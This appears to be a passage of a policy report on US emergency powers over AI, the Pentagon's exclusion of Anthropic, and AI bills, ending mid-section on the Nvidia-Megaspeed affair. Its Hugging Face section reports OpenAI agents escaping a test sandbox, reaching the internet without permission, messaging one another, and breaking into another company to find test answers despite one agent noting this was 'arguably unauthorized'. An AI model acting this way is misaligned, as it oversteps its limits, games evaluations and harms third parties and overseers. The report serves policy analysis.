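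| Use | Power | Trigger | What it permits | Whom it reaches most easily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | IEEPA (1977) | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | Freezing assets, banning transactions | Foreign parties and Americans who deal with them |
| Stop | Export controls | A national security or foreign policy reason | Licences for chips, model weights and foreigners' access | Foreign customers, through American exporters |
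| Stop, in government only | Supply-chain-risk exclusions | A department head's written finding | Removing a product from federal systems and contracts | Federal suppliers |
| Stop or take over | Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | War or a threat of war, for wired networks | Closing or running communication facilities | Anyone in the United States |
| Stop or keep running | Emergency grid orders | A power shortage or a malicious attack on the grid | Instructions on what to run or disconnect | Utilities and power plants |
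| Hurry or commandeer | Defense Production Act (1950) | A finding that national defence needs something | Priority for government orders, subsidies, demands for information | American companies |

### Declaring an emergency

The National Emergencies Act of 1976 sets out how a president declares an emergency but does not define one. The declaration gives him no power by itself. He must name the other statutes he intends to use, and more than a hundred contain powers that become available in an emergency.

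IEEPA, the law behind Trump's failed orders against TikTok in 2020, is the most useful of these against foreign technology. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the president must identify an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that originates largely outside the United States and declare an emergency over it. He may then investigate, block, regulate or prohibit transactions in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest.

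Since January 2025, Treasury Department rules under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) have barred Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop certain advanced AI systems, including any trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. IEEPA would be much harder to use against a purely American model. Several American AI companies have foreign shareholders, so a government lawyer could claim that foreigners had an interest in the companies' property. But the threat would still have to come largely from abroad, and the Berman amendments might protect published weights.

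The Supreme Court limited IEEPA further in *Learning Resources*. Trump had used the law since February 2025 to put tariffs on imports from almost every country, which no president had done before. On 20 February 2026 the Court ruled 6–3 that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to tax them. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that the six justices in the majority disagreed about the major questions doctrine, which requires clear permission from Congress before the executive takes steps of great economic or political significance. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues applied the doctrine and saw no exception for emergency statutes. The other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough.

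Roberts's passage on the doctrine is not binding, but a president who read "regulate" broadly enough to cover a licensing system for AI models should expect the same objection. The ruling hardly affects sanctions or import bans, which the Court treated as the statute's normal uses. It did narrow a 1981 precedent that had given presidents more room by letting the executive suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran, although IEEPA's text did not authorise it. The Court now called that decision "exceedingly narrow".

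### Communications and exports

Section 706 of the Communications Act comes closest to letting a president switch off a data centre. Once he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may close any facility for wire communication or put it under government control, with compensation to the owner. He may do the same to radio stations after proclaiming only a public peril or disaster. Franklin Roosevelt used the section after Pearl Harbor, and no president has used it on the internet. The government could argue that the section covers data centres because they depend on wired links, but Congress wrote it with telephones and telegraphs in mind. A president would also have to describe an AI failure as a threat of war, which would be plausible only if he blamed a foreign state.

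Export controls do not require an emergency. Under a 2018 law, the Commerce Department can require a licence to send chips or other advanced technology abroad, and can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States also counts as an export. Congress exempted most of these decisions from ordinary court review.

In June 2026 the department instructed Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the closest the government has come to stopping an American model. A developer that could not check every user's nationality would have to withdraw its model from everyone, so a president could use such an order to take a model off the American market until the developer could verify its users.

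### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act, which Harry Truman signed during the Korean War, is better suited to acceleration. According to the Associated Press' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon's Anthropic ultimatum* (2026), the government can use it to make companies fill defence orders before those of other customers, offer loans and other incentives for production, and arrange voluntary agreements with industry. After an AI crisis, a president could use the first power to make Nvidia supply chips to a military laboratory before other customers, or to claim part of a data centre's capacity for defensive AI.

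Presidents have interpreted "national defence" broadly when using the Defense Production Act. Bill Clinton and George W. Bush used the act to keep electricity and gas flowing to California's utilities during an energy crisis, and Joe Biden used it during a shortage of baby formula. In June 2026 Trump invoked it to organise voluntary agreements on munitions (CBS News, *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*). By October the administration was directing the act's money to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York (Roll Call, *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects*, 2026). Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, argues that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for subsidising favoured industries. A president who called data centres a defence need would be continuing that practice.

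He could also speed up data centres without the act. On his first day back in office, Trump declared a national energy emergency, arguing in part that America's technological lead depended on reliable power, and told agencies to use their emergency powers to speed up energy projects.

The government has used the Defense Production Act to regulate AI once. Biden's executive order of October 2023 used the Act's provisions for collecting information about industry to impose a reporting duty on American developers without a new statute. Companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. Critics objected that Congress had meant those provisions for surveys of industrial capacity, not continuing oversight of software. No court decided the question, because Trump revoked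 the order in January 2025.

Most of the act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, and the renewal in force in early 2026 ran only to 30 September. A president would need another renewal to compel a company under the act after that date. The October pipeline money does not show whether Congress passed one, because agencies can keep spending funds provided earlier.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

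The harshest use of national security powers against an American AI developer grew out of a contract dispute, not an AI incident. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those against lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in mass surveillance.

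| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gives Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms |
| 26 February | Amodei refuses in public |
| 27 February | Trump tells every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars military contractors from any business with the company |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally declares Anthropic a supply chain risk, under two statutes |
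| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and in Washington |
| Late March | Judge Rita Lin, in California, suspends the measures before her |
| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend the designation under the other statute |
| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules 2–1 for the Pentagon |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

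In his ultimatum, Hegseth threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a danger to national security or to treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile. Joel Dodge, a lawyer at Vanderbilt University, told the Associated Press that nobody had ever used the act to dictate a company's terms of service. Hegseth chose exclusion, so the courts never had to decide whether a president can order a developer to remove a model's limits.

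The government had little evidence of danger. Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, wrote a four-page memorandum warning that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government later argued instead that a future update might contain sabotage. Two days after the memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April, government agencies began working with Anthropic on Mythos.

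Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the measures exceeded section 3252, the statute before her. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about foreign attacks through the global technology industry, and it defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". It did not give Hegseth the power to bar contractors from all dealings with a company. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue.

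The case in Washington concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Department of Homeland Security used against DeepSeek. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the act covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions and accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but thought the definition depended "on what Anthropic does, not why". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation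 of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

The Pentagon may therefore remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the Washington case as still open in mid-November.

This is a form of spillover, since Congress passed the 2018 act largely out of concern about foreign suppliers and the Pentagon used it against an American one. But the spillover did not make AI safer, because the government excluded Anthropic for keeping two restrictions. Anthropic's competitors had reason to be more accommodating, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. Under the appeals court's reading, almost any developer that trains its model to refuse requests could lose defence work. A president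 worried about safety could use the same power against a model with weak safeguards, but he could only stop the government from using that model.

### What courts and Congress can undo

The main precedent against a president who acts without a statute is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952 Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him that power. In a concurring opinion that later courts have relied on heavily, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised his action and weakest when he defies its will. In 1952 the Defense Production Act let the president requisition property, but Truman's lawyers thought the process too slow, and Congress let that power expire the next year.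 A president who seized a data centre today would therefore have even less support in the act than Truman had.

*Youngstown* did not help Anthropic challenge Trump's order that every agency stop using Claude. Lin rejected the argument that he had no authority to give the order, because Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his powers. Courts are more willing to protect a company's property from the president than its government contracts.

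The First Amendment helped Anthropic in California because Trump and Hegseth had publicly attacked the company's views, but the appeals court in Washington rejected its free speech claim. A developer would have a weaker claim of retaliation if the government acted against its model after a disaster and did not mention the developer's opinions. The developer could still argue that the model's code and answers are speech, a question the Supreme Court has not decided.

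Congress can end an emergency by joint resolution, but the president can veto it. The 1976 act originally let the two chambers end one without his signature, but the Supreme Court struck down that kind of arrangement in 1983, and Congress changed the act two years later. In 2019 both chambers voted twice to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, and failed both times to override his veto. By early 2026 Congress had ended only one emergency this way, in April 2023, when it closed the COVID-19 emergency a month before Biden planned to. An emergency that isn't ended early lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which he may do without limit. Jimmy Carter's 1979 emergency over Iran has lasted more than four decades.

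In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers*, Somin (2026) urged Congress in November to start limiting these powers. Heath (2026) had raised a similar worry in June, arguing in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* that Trump's latest executive order on AI rested on broad executive discretion and was meant to avoid ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A president could make emergency rules for AI developers quickly, but the next president could drop them just as quickly, as Trump dropped Biden's reporting duty.

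### The first day after a blackout

In the imagined January blackout, two million people lose power and sixty die. Suppose intelligence agencies tell the president by morning, with high confidence, that hackers working for the Chinese state used an AI agent to attack the grid.

The president would not need to declare a new emergency. In August 2026 Trump declared one over the electrical grid and let the energy secretary prohibit transactions with foreign entities that pose security risks (Willrich, 2026, *White House Releases Executive Order Declaring a National Emergency*). Another emergency, declared over cyberattacks in 2015, lets the Treasury freeze the assets of those responsible. The Commerce Department could add Chinese AI companies to the Entity List and send letters to chip makers the same day.

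Some emergency orders would bind Americans. After a malicious electronic attack on the grid, the president can declare a grid security emergency, and the energy secretary can then issue orders to utilities for up to fifteen days without a hearing. The secretary could order them to disconnect any AI agent from their control systems. The Defense Production Act, if in force, would let the government get replacement transformers, and computing power to build defensive AI, ahead of other customers.

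A foreign attack has quickly led to binding rules at home before. On 7 May 2021, criminals whom the FBI identified as the DarkSide group forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down the largest fuel pipeline on the East Coast. Within three weeks the Transportation Security Administration, which Congress had created after September 11, ordered pipeline operators to report cyberattacks within twelve hours. The order applied to the operators, as potential targets, and not to the makers of the software they used.

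If the agent instead belonged to an American company, no foreigner was involved, and it cut the power by installing a faulty update, the president would lose most of his options. IEEPA requires a threat from abroad, and section 706 requires war or a threat of war before he can act on wired networks. A faulty update is not a malicious act, so he could not easily declare a grid security emergency. The energy secretary could still order power plants to run under an older provision for electricity shortages. In January 2026 the Energy Department used that provision during a winter storm to let the Texas grid operator call on backup generators at data centres. The provision would help to restore power, but it was not written to make a developer withdraw its model.

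The president could stop federal agencies from using the agent, but the utilities that had bought it could keep using it. If the Defense Production Act was in force, he could use it as Biden had, to demand the company's test results and incident logs. He could also ask the company to switch the agent off, and with sixty people dead it would probably agree. If it refused and he ordered a shutdown without a statute, the company could sue and cite *Youngstown*. Truman held the steel mills for almost eight weeks before he lost that case, so even an unlawful order might keep a model offline during the worst of a crisis. Legislators have since proposed a shutdown bill. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary.

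The president would also have a reason to look for a foreign link. Courts rarely question a president's finding that an emergency exists, so even a low-confidence report of hidden commands on a server in Shenzhen might be enough to invoke IEEPA. The president could announce sanctions the same day, but they would apply to the Chinese firm that rented the server, and the American company's agent could keep running in other states.

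## The Hugging Face intrusion by OpenAI's agents and the response, July–December 2026

In July 2026 AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of another American company, Hugging Face, which is based in New York and hosts AI models and datasets. No foreign government was involved. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models escaped the closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. Writers who expect a disaster to bring binding rules usually imagine one caused, as this was, by a large AI company that people can name and blame. By early December Congress had passed no such rules.

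The damage was small. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with publicly available models.

### Five days without a culprit

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, the day Moonshot released Kimi K3. It said an autonomous AI agent had carried out the whole attack over a weekend, in many thousands of actions. It had told law enforcement but did not know who was responsible or which model the agent ran on. It suggested that the attacker might have tricked a commercial model into ignoring its safeguards or used an open-weight model that had no restrictions. In both cases, it assumed that an outsider had deliberately directed the agent to attack.

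Others made the same assumption. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (20 July 2026) presented the breach as a sign that hackers were moving from AI-assisted to AI-led attacks. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* mentions "days of speculation" about an external agent. Even that article, published after OpenAI's admission, quoted a security adviser who spoke of a "next phase of AI-powered cyber crime".

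If nobody had come forward, the possibility that the attack used an open-weight model could have become politically useful. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China, and Kimi K3 was about to revive proposals in Washington to restrict them. But the only Chinese model known to have been involved was used by the defenders. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, a Chinese company on the Entity List. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

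OpenAI's security staff noticed unusual activity on their own network on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) announced that its models had carried out the attack. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable unreleased model. A week later OpenAI added that the models had also entered four accounts on other services during the same episode, and a few more during other tests.

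This is the firmest attribution in any of the AI cases because OpenAI was reporting on its own agents. It had reason to play down its mistakes but none to invent the attack. Anthropic, by contrast, was the main source for its 2025 report of an espionage campaign by somebody else. Other AI executives still demanded more detail from OpenAI, and at a press event on 23 July its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions because the company was still investigating, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups that study AI risk, published their own the same day.

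### A rogue machine or a careless company

The agents belonged to OpenAI, but that did not settle who was to blame. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the office of Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, describes GPT-5.6 Sol as having gone "rogue". Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, told The Korea Times that the attack showed the highest level of autonomy yet seen when a language model was used for hacking. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI similarly called the episode a "warning shot" and wrote that agents could now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

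Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam whom The Korea Times also quotes, thought this kind of language shifted blame away from OpenAI, because people had chosen to turn off the protections that stop its public models from hacking. OpenAI ran the test without them to measure what its models could do at their most dangerous. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, similarly described "a system that was directed to do something, and then did it". But he used that description to argue that the incident did not justify a new law.

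OpenAI's August account supports part of each view. It shows that the company missed warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent reach the internet without permission and other agents leave messages for one another. The managers who handled an outage in early July did not understand how much that mattered. They repaired the affected system and let the tests continue, and by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

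OpenAI had directed the agents to solve a set of hacking exercises, not to attack other companies. One agent described the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" in its logged reasoning, and the attack went ahead. Many of the agents already had the correct answers but carried on because they wrongly concluded that the test would also check how they had found them. OpenAI was still to blame for the attack because it had not contained the agents.

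Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, instead said that AI safety needed "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere". Thomas Wolf, his co-founder, argued that a company under attack needs models close to the best ones within hours or minutes, and should not have to apply to a closed platform for them. OpenAI also wanted defenders to have better AI, but through its own programme for approved users, which it opened to Hugging Face. It warned that other companies' models, including open-source ones, would soon be as capable. Yudkowsky and Soares had expected AI companies to call for more AI, and this time the victim did so as well. Hugging Face's business is open models, and it had just found commercial models useless in an emergency.

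President Trump and Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, later made the case for racing China. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican congressman from Pennsylvania, drew the opposite conclusion. In a television interview on 29 November, he described the intrusion as an attack by bots acting without human intervention. In CBS News' *GOP Rep. Fitzpatrick warns of a "very, very dangerous place"*, he called this "a problem for the world — and that includes China" and said that Beijing should want to help set limits. Securitization theory calls whatever is presented as under threat the "referent object", which was the nation for Johnson and the world for Fitzpatrick.

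### Two bills written before the admission

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission, Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. The text in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face's first public statement, though Reason called the bill a "knee-jerk reaction to a single incident". The sponsors also had in mind the June export order against Anthropic's models. Lieu complained that Washington had to "improvise with a blunt trade instrument" not designed for AI emergencies.

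A second bill, the FRONTIER Act, was also introduced on 23 July. Its sponsor was Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was among its backers. It developed from a 269-page draft that the two had published on 4 June. The table compares the shutdown bill with that draft, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

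| | AI Kill Switch Act | June draft behind the FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | At least $500 million in revenue the previous year from an AI system whose computing power would cost more than $100 million | More than $500 million in annual revenue, and among the developers of the most powerful models |
| Harm it aims at | At least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended behaviour, or a loss of control | A foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage |
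| Main duties | Be able to slow, suspend or shut down the system, and obey emergency orders to do so | Publish a safety plan and hire independent auditors every six months |
| Largest fine | $2 million a day, or $20 million for defying an emergency order | $1 million a day for each violation |
| State laws | Not mentioned | Blocks state laws on how companies build models, for three years |

Under the shutdown bill, the secretary of homeland security would issue the emergency orders after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. An order would have to be proportionate, so it might only limit access to a model or disable one ability. The company would carry it out itself and keep the model's parameters and records for investigators. It could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force meanwhile, and no answer within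 five days would in effect be a refusal. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. The president lacked such a statute in the imagined case of the faulty update that blacks out a region.

The bill might not have covered the incident that its sponsors cited. It covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were being tested at the time. Officials could have argued that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left theirs. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI's lawyers could have argued that the incident was still excluded.

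A shutdown power would also have made little difference in July, because nobody would have used it until they noticed a problem. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 10 and 13 July, and OpenAI began stopping the tests on the 19th, the day its alarm went off. The duty to report serious incidents within 15 days looks more useful. If OpenAI had treated what its team saw in late May as a loss of control, it would have had to report it to the government by about mid-June, almost a month before the attack. The same exemption for testing could have applied here too, although the May behaviour happened during training.

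Thierer's objections were more general, and neither his nor Reason's depended on China. He thought it very unlikely that the government could use such a law quickly enough to stop an intrusion, and far more likely that officials would misuse it. He also expected companies to do the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. Reason cited America's lack of a commercial drone industry as an example of the harm safety rules can do.

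The bill's supporters presented it as a way to stay ahead. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network said that "brakes are the reason cars go fast" and that the bill would let American AI accelerate. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute said the power to deactivate dangerous systems was necessary to guarantee American leadership. The bill does not mention nationality, so it would apply to a foreign company of the same size. But it covers companies that offer their AI through an online service or a similar mechanism, so it would do little about an open-weight model that other people had already downloaded.

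The FRONTIER Act ran into trouble over state laws. The June draft would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with a federal system. Business software groups liked it, but consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the main US trade union federation, attacked the block on state laws. Lieu and the other co-chairs of a Democratic commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026). The intrusion, which came later, did not bring the two camps together, and they introduced separate bills on the same day. In mid-September the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing, which Obernolte hoped to get in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

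### What the government and the companies did

The responses to the intrusion, and to the wider alarm about AI that followed in September, had very different legal force.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act and FRONTIER Act | None unless Congress passes them |
| Early August | Government security review of advanced models before release | Voluntary |
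| Early September | Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, opens an investigation into OpenAI | An inquiry into one company, which sets no rules |
| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic urges AI companies to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agree | None |
| September | The United States and China agree to hold a dialogue on AI | Talks only |
| 29 September | Trump and six technology executives sign an accord on AI | Voluntary |
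| November | House members form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus | None |

The intrusion produced bills within two days but no general alarm in Congress, which soon left for its summer recess. When members returned on 14 September, they were reacting mostly to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He had quit on 8 September and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". Amodei's essay followed four days later. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026) credits Coxon with setting off the alarm and treats the intrusion as background.

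The executives' position was unusual, though Fitzpatrick exaggerated when he said that no industry had ever before asked Congress to regulate it. He gave a good explanation for their position, which is that each company thinks limits are needed but none wants to accept them while a competitor does not. A federal law could solve that problem among American companies, but it would not solve it between the United States and China, as Tan's model of the race shows, because American rules would leave China's incentives unchanged.

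On 14 September Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), and posted that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The day before, Johnson had told CNN that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted such a session. Senate Democrats asked for a classified briefing on the testing of advanced models, Chinese access to chips and the danger of AI-assisted attacks on American infrastructure.

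Two weeks later Trump signed the accord, along with Amodei, Altman, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. The accord provides for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it leaves open the possibility of later regulation. The June draft also centered on outside audits, but it would have made them compulsory and fined companies that did not comply. The accord does not make audits compulsory, and Trump spoke of "self-policing".

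The dialogue with China had even less effect on developers. Beijing cited it in October when it complained about the DeepSeek order. But it gives the two governments a place to discuss limits that would bind both, which Fitzpatrick wanted and neither a shutdown bill nor a voluntary accord can provide.

The binding rules on American developers came from the states. California, New York and Illinois had passed their safety laws for advanced models before the intrusion. More states have passed AI laws since, and Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits, told AP that this was putting pressure on Congress. Cruz's failed ban and Trump's order of December 2025 had both aimed to stop states from passing such laws.

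### The midterms and the next Congress

Democrats won both chambers on 3 November. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate from January 2027. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. Because the question combined AI with data centres, some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills or a nearby data centre and not concerned about agents that escape from tests. Democrats also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and full control of six more states, so state laws may multiply faster than federal ones.

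The new majority is too small to make AI law without Republicans. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, which means at least four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. If every member voted and every Democrat was in favour, that would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

Some Republicans are willing to work with Democrats on AI. Moran co-chairs the AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer, and more than two dozen House members had joined by the end of November. They plan to help write AI bills and to respond quickly when an AI system malfunctions or somebody takes control of it. They will call their contacts in industry, government and the intelligence agencies, work out what caused the incident and advise Congress. In July Hugging Face spent five days without knowing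 who had attacked it. If the caucus can get reliable information within a day, it could prevent a false accusation from shaping the debate. But it will depend on what the companies choose to tell it unless Congress makes reporting compulsory.

Trahan was meanwhile rewriting the FRONTIER Act. Her version would override only state laws that were less strict than the federal rules. It would also require more reporting of safety incidents, and companies would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement, and submit to audits of it. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him. Blocking state laws had been the bill's main appeal to Republicans and the industry. Without it, the bill will be easier to pass in the House, but it will be harder to get four Republican senators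 to support it.

Fitzpatrick's support depended on China accepting limits too. He said that America could stay competitive under some limits, but that the outcome was "obvious" if American companies accepted them and China did not. He compared the problem to climate change, which no single country can solve, and wanted Washington to work with its allies to press its adversaries to comply. Taken literally, his condition would delay any American law until there was a treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union took almost five years to get from the first test ban talks to the Limited Test Ban Treaty, and seismographs could help them check compliance. Nobody has an equally reliable way to check from abroad what a Chinese or American laboratory is training. Hawley, Luna and Moran did not attach Fitzpatrick's condition to the action they called for in 2026, and Fitzpatrick lost his seat in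 November.

In early December, AP found no consensus in Congress on what an AI law should contain. Members disagreed about whether federal rules should override state ones and whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted to ban superintelligence permanently, while others wanted little more than mandatory incident reporting. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested that Democrats fit their proposals to a legislative framework that the White House published in March. In it, the White House asked Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, all of which Congress could do without addressing what went wrong at OpenAI in July.

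### Why the intrusion brought no federal rule

The simplest explanation is that the intrusion did too little harm. Nobody died, and the known victims were technology companies and a few account holders. Hugging Face thanked OpenAI for its help, so there was no angry victim to testify as Megan Garcia had against chatbots. The shutdown bill sets its threshold for harm at 10 deaths or $100 million. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who had run technology businesses, told AP in September that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment", and he apparently did not count the July intrusion as one.

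The other explanation is that the race argument blocked action. Trump and Johnson both used it in public, and either could have stopped a bill, since Johnson could keep it off the House floor and Trump could veto it. CBS News reported that Trump opposed guardrails because he wanted to beat China. AP added a second motive, that he sees AI as driving the American stock market.

Neither explanation accounts for the delays over the summer. The shutdown bill and the FRONTIER Act stalled in July and August, weeks before Johnson warned of losing to China. Congress was in recess for part of that time, and in mid-September the House had four working days left before the campaign. The June draft had been split into 11 bills to avoid needing approval from as many as eight committees, but Obernolte still called the process "frustratingly slow". Democrats and Republicans disagreed about state laws. Congress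 had also repeatedly failed to pass a popular bill on children's online safety, which has nothing to do with China. Senator Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, asked, "Did we balance a budget?" and wondered why anyone expected Congress to get AI done.

The race argument explains more of what happened in September. By then, the executives of the leading AI companies were asking for limits, members of both parties had bills ready, and some Republicans wanted an emergency session. Legislators had a chance to act, but the president and the Speaker ended it by invoking competition with China. Trump signed the accord two weeks later, which suggests he still felt he had to offer something. Nobody can know whether a bill would have passed if the two men had said nothing, and the disputes over state laws make it doubtful.

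Comparing the intrusion with the Claude espionage case of 2025 gives some idea of what difference a domestic culprit made. In both incidents an American model broke into other organisations without causing visible harm to the public. Chinese hackers were behind the espionage case, and the House hearing on it produced no proposal for a binding safety standard. In 2026, members of both parties put forward two bills that would bind American developers, a Republican senator investigated an American company, and people were still citing the intrusion in arguments for rules four months later. But the difference may owe as much to the extra months of AI progress and the election year as to who was at fault, and the sponsors had drafted both bills before they knew about OpenAI's part in the attack.

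A larger accident of the same kind would better distinguish between the explanations. If an American company's agents killed fifty people and Congress passed the shutdown bill within weeks, the July intrusion would have been too small to produce that response. If Johnson instead repeated the answer he gave CNN and Republicans accepted it, the evidence for the race argument would be much stronger than it was in 2026.

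## The Nvidia and Megaspeed affair and chip export rules, October–December 2026

On 29 October 2026, three months after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, The New York Times reported that Chinese intelligence may have reached Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Swan, Haberman and colleagues wrote in *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang reportedly targeted in Chinese spy plot* that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang, an executive of the Singapore data centre company Megaspeed, was passing information to Beijing. They also wrote that she had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, who is not related to her. The affair involved suspected Chinese spying and the chips that AI depends on, but no AI system had malfunctioned or attacked anyone. Within three weeks the federal government had put new binding rules into force.

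The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. In return, Nvidia would pay 25 per cent on each sale, according to 24.hu's *Rizikós döntést hozott Trump* (2025). Chinese companies could also use Nvidia's chips by renting computing power from Megaspeed in places like Malaysia. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024 because it suspected the company was also passing chips on to China. Investigators who visited its Malaysian data centre found Nvidia equipment still in boxes, and by 2025 Megaspeed had been accused of helping to smuggle $2 billion worth of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang may have been the target of a spy*. Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal "no sell" list in June 2025,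 and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. Megaspeed says its business is lawful.

### How firm the accusation was

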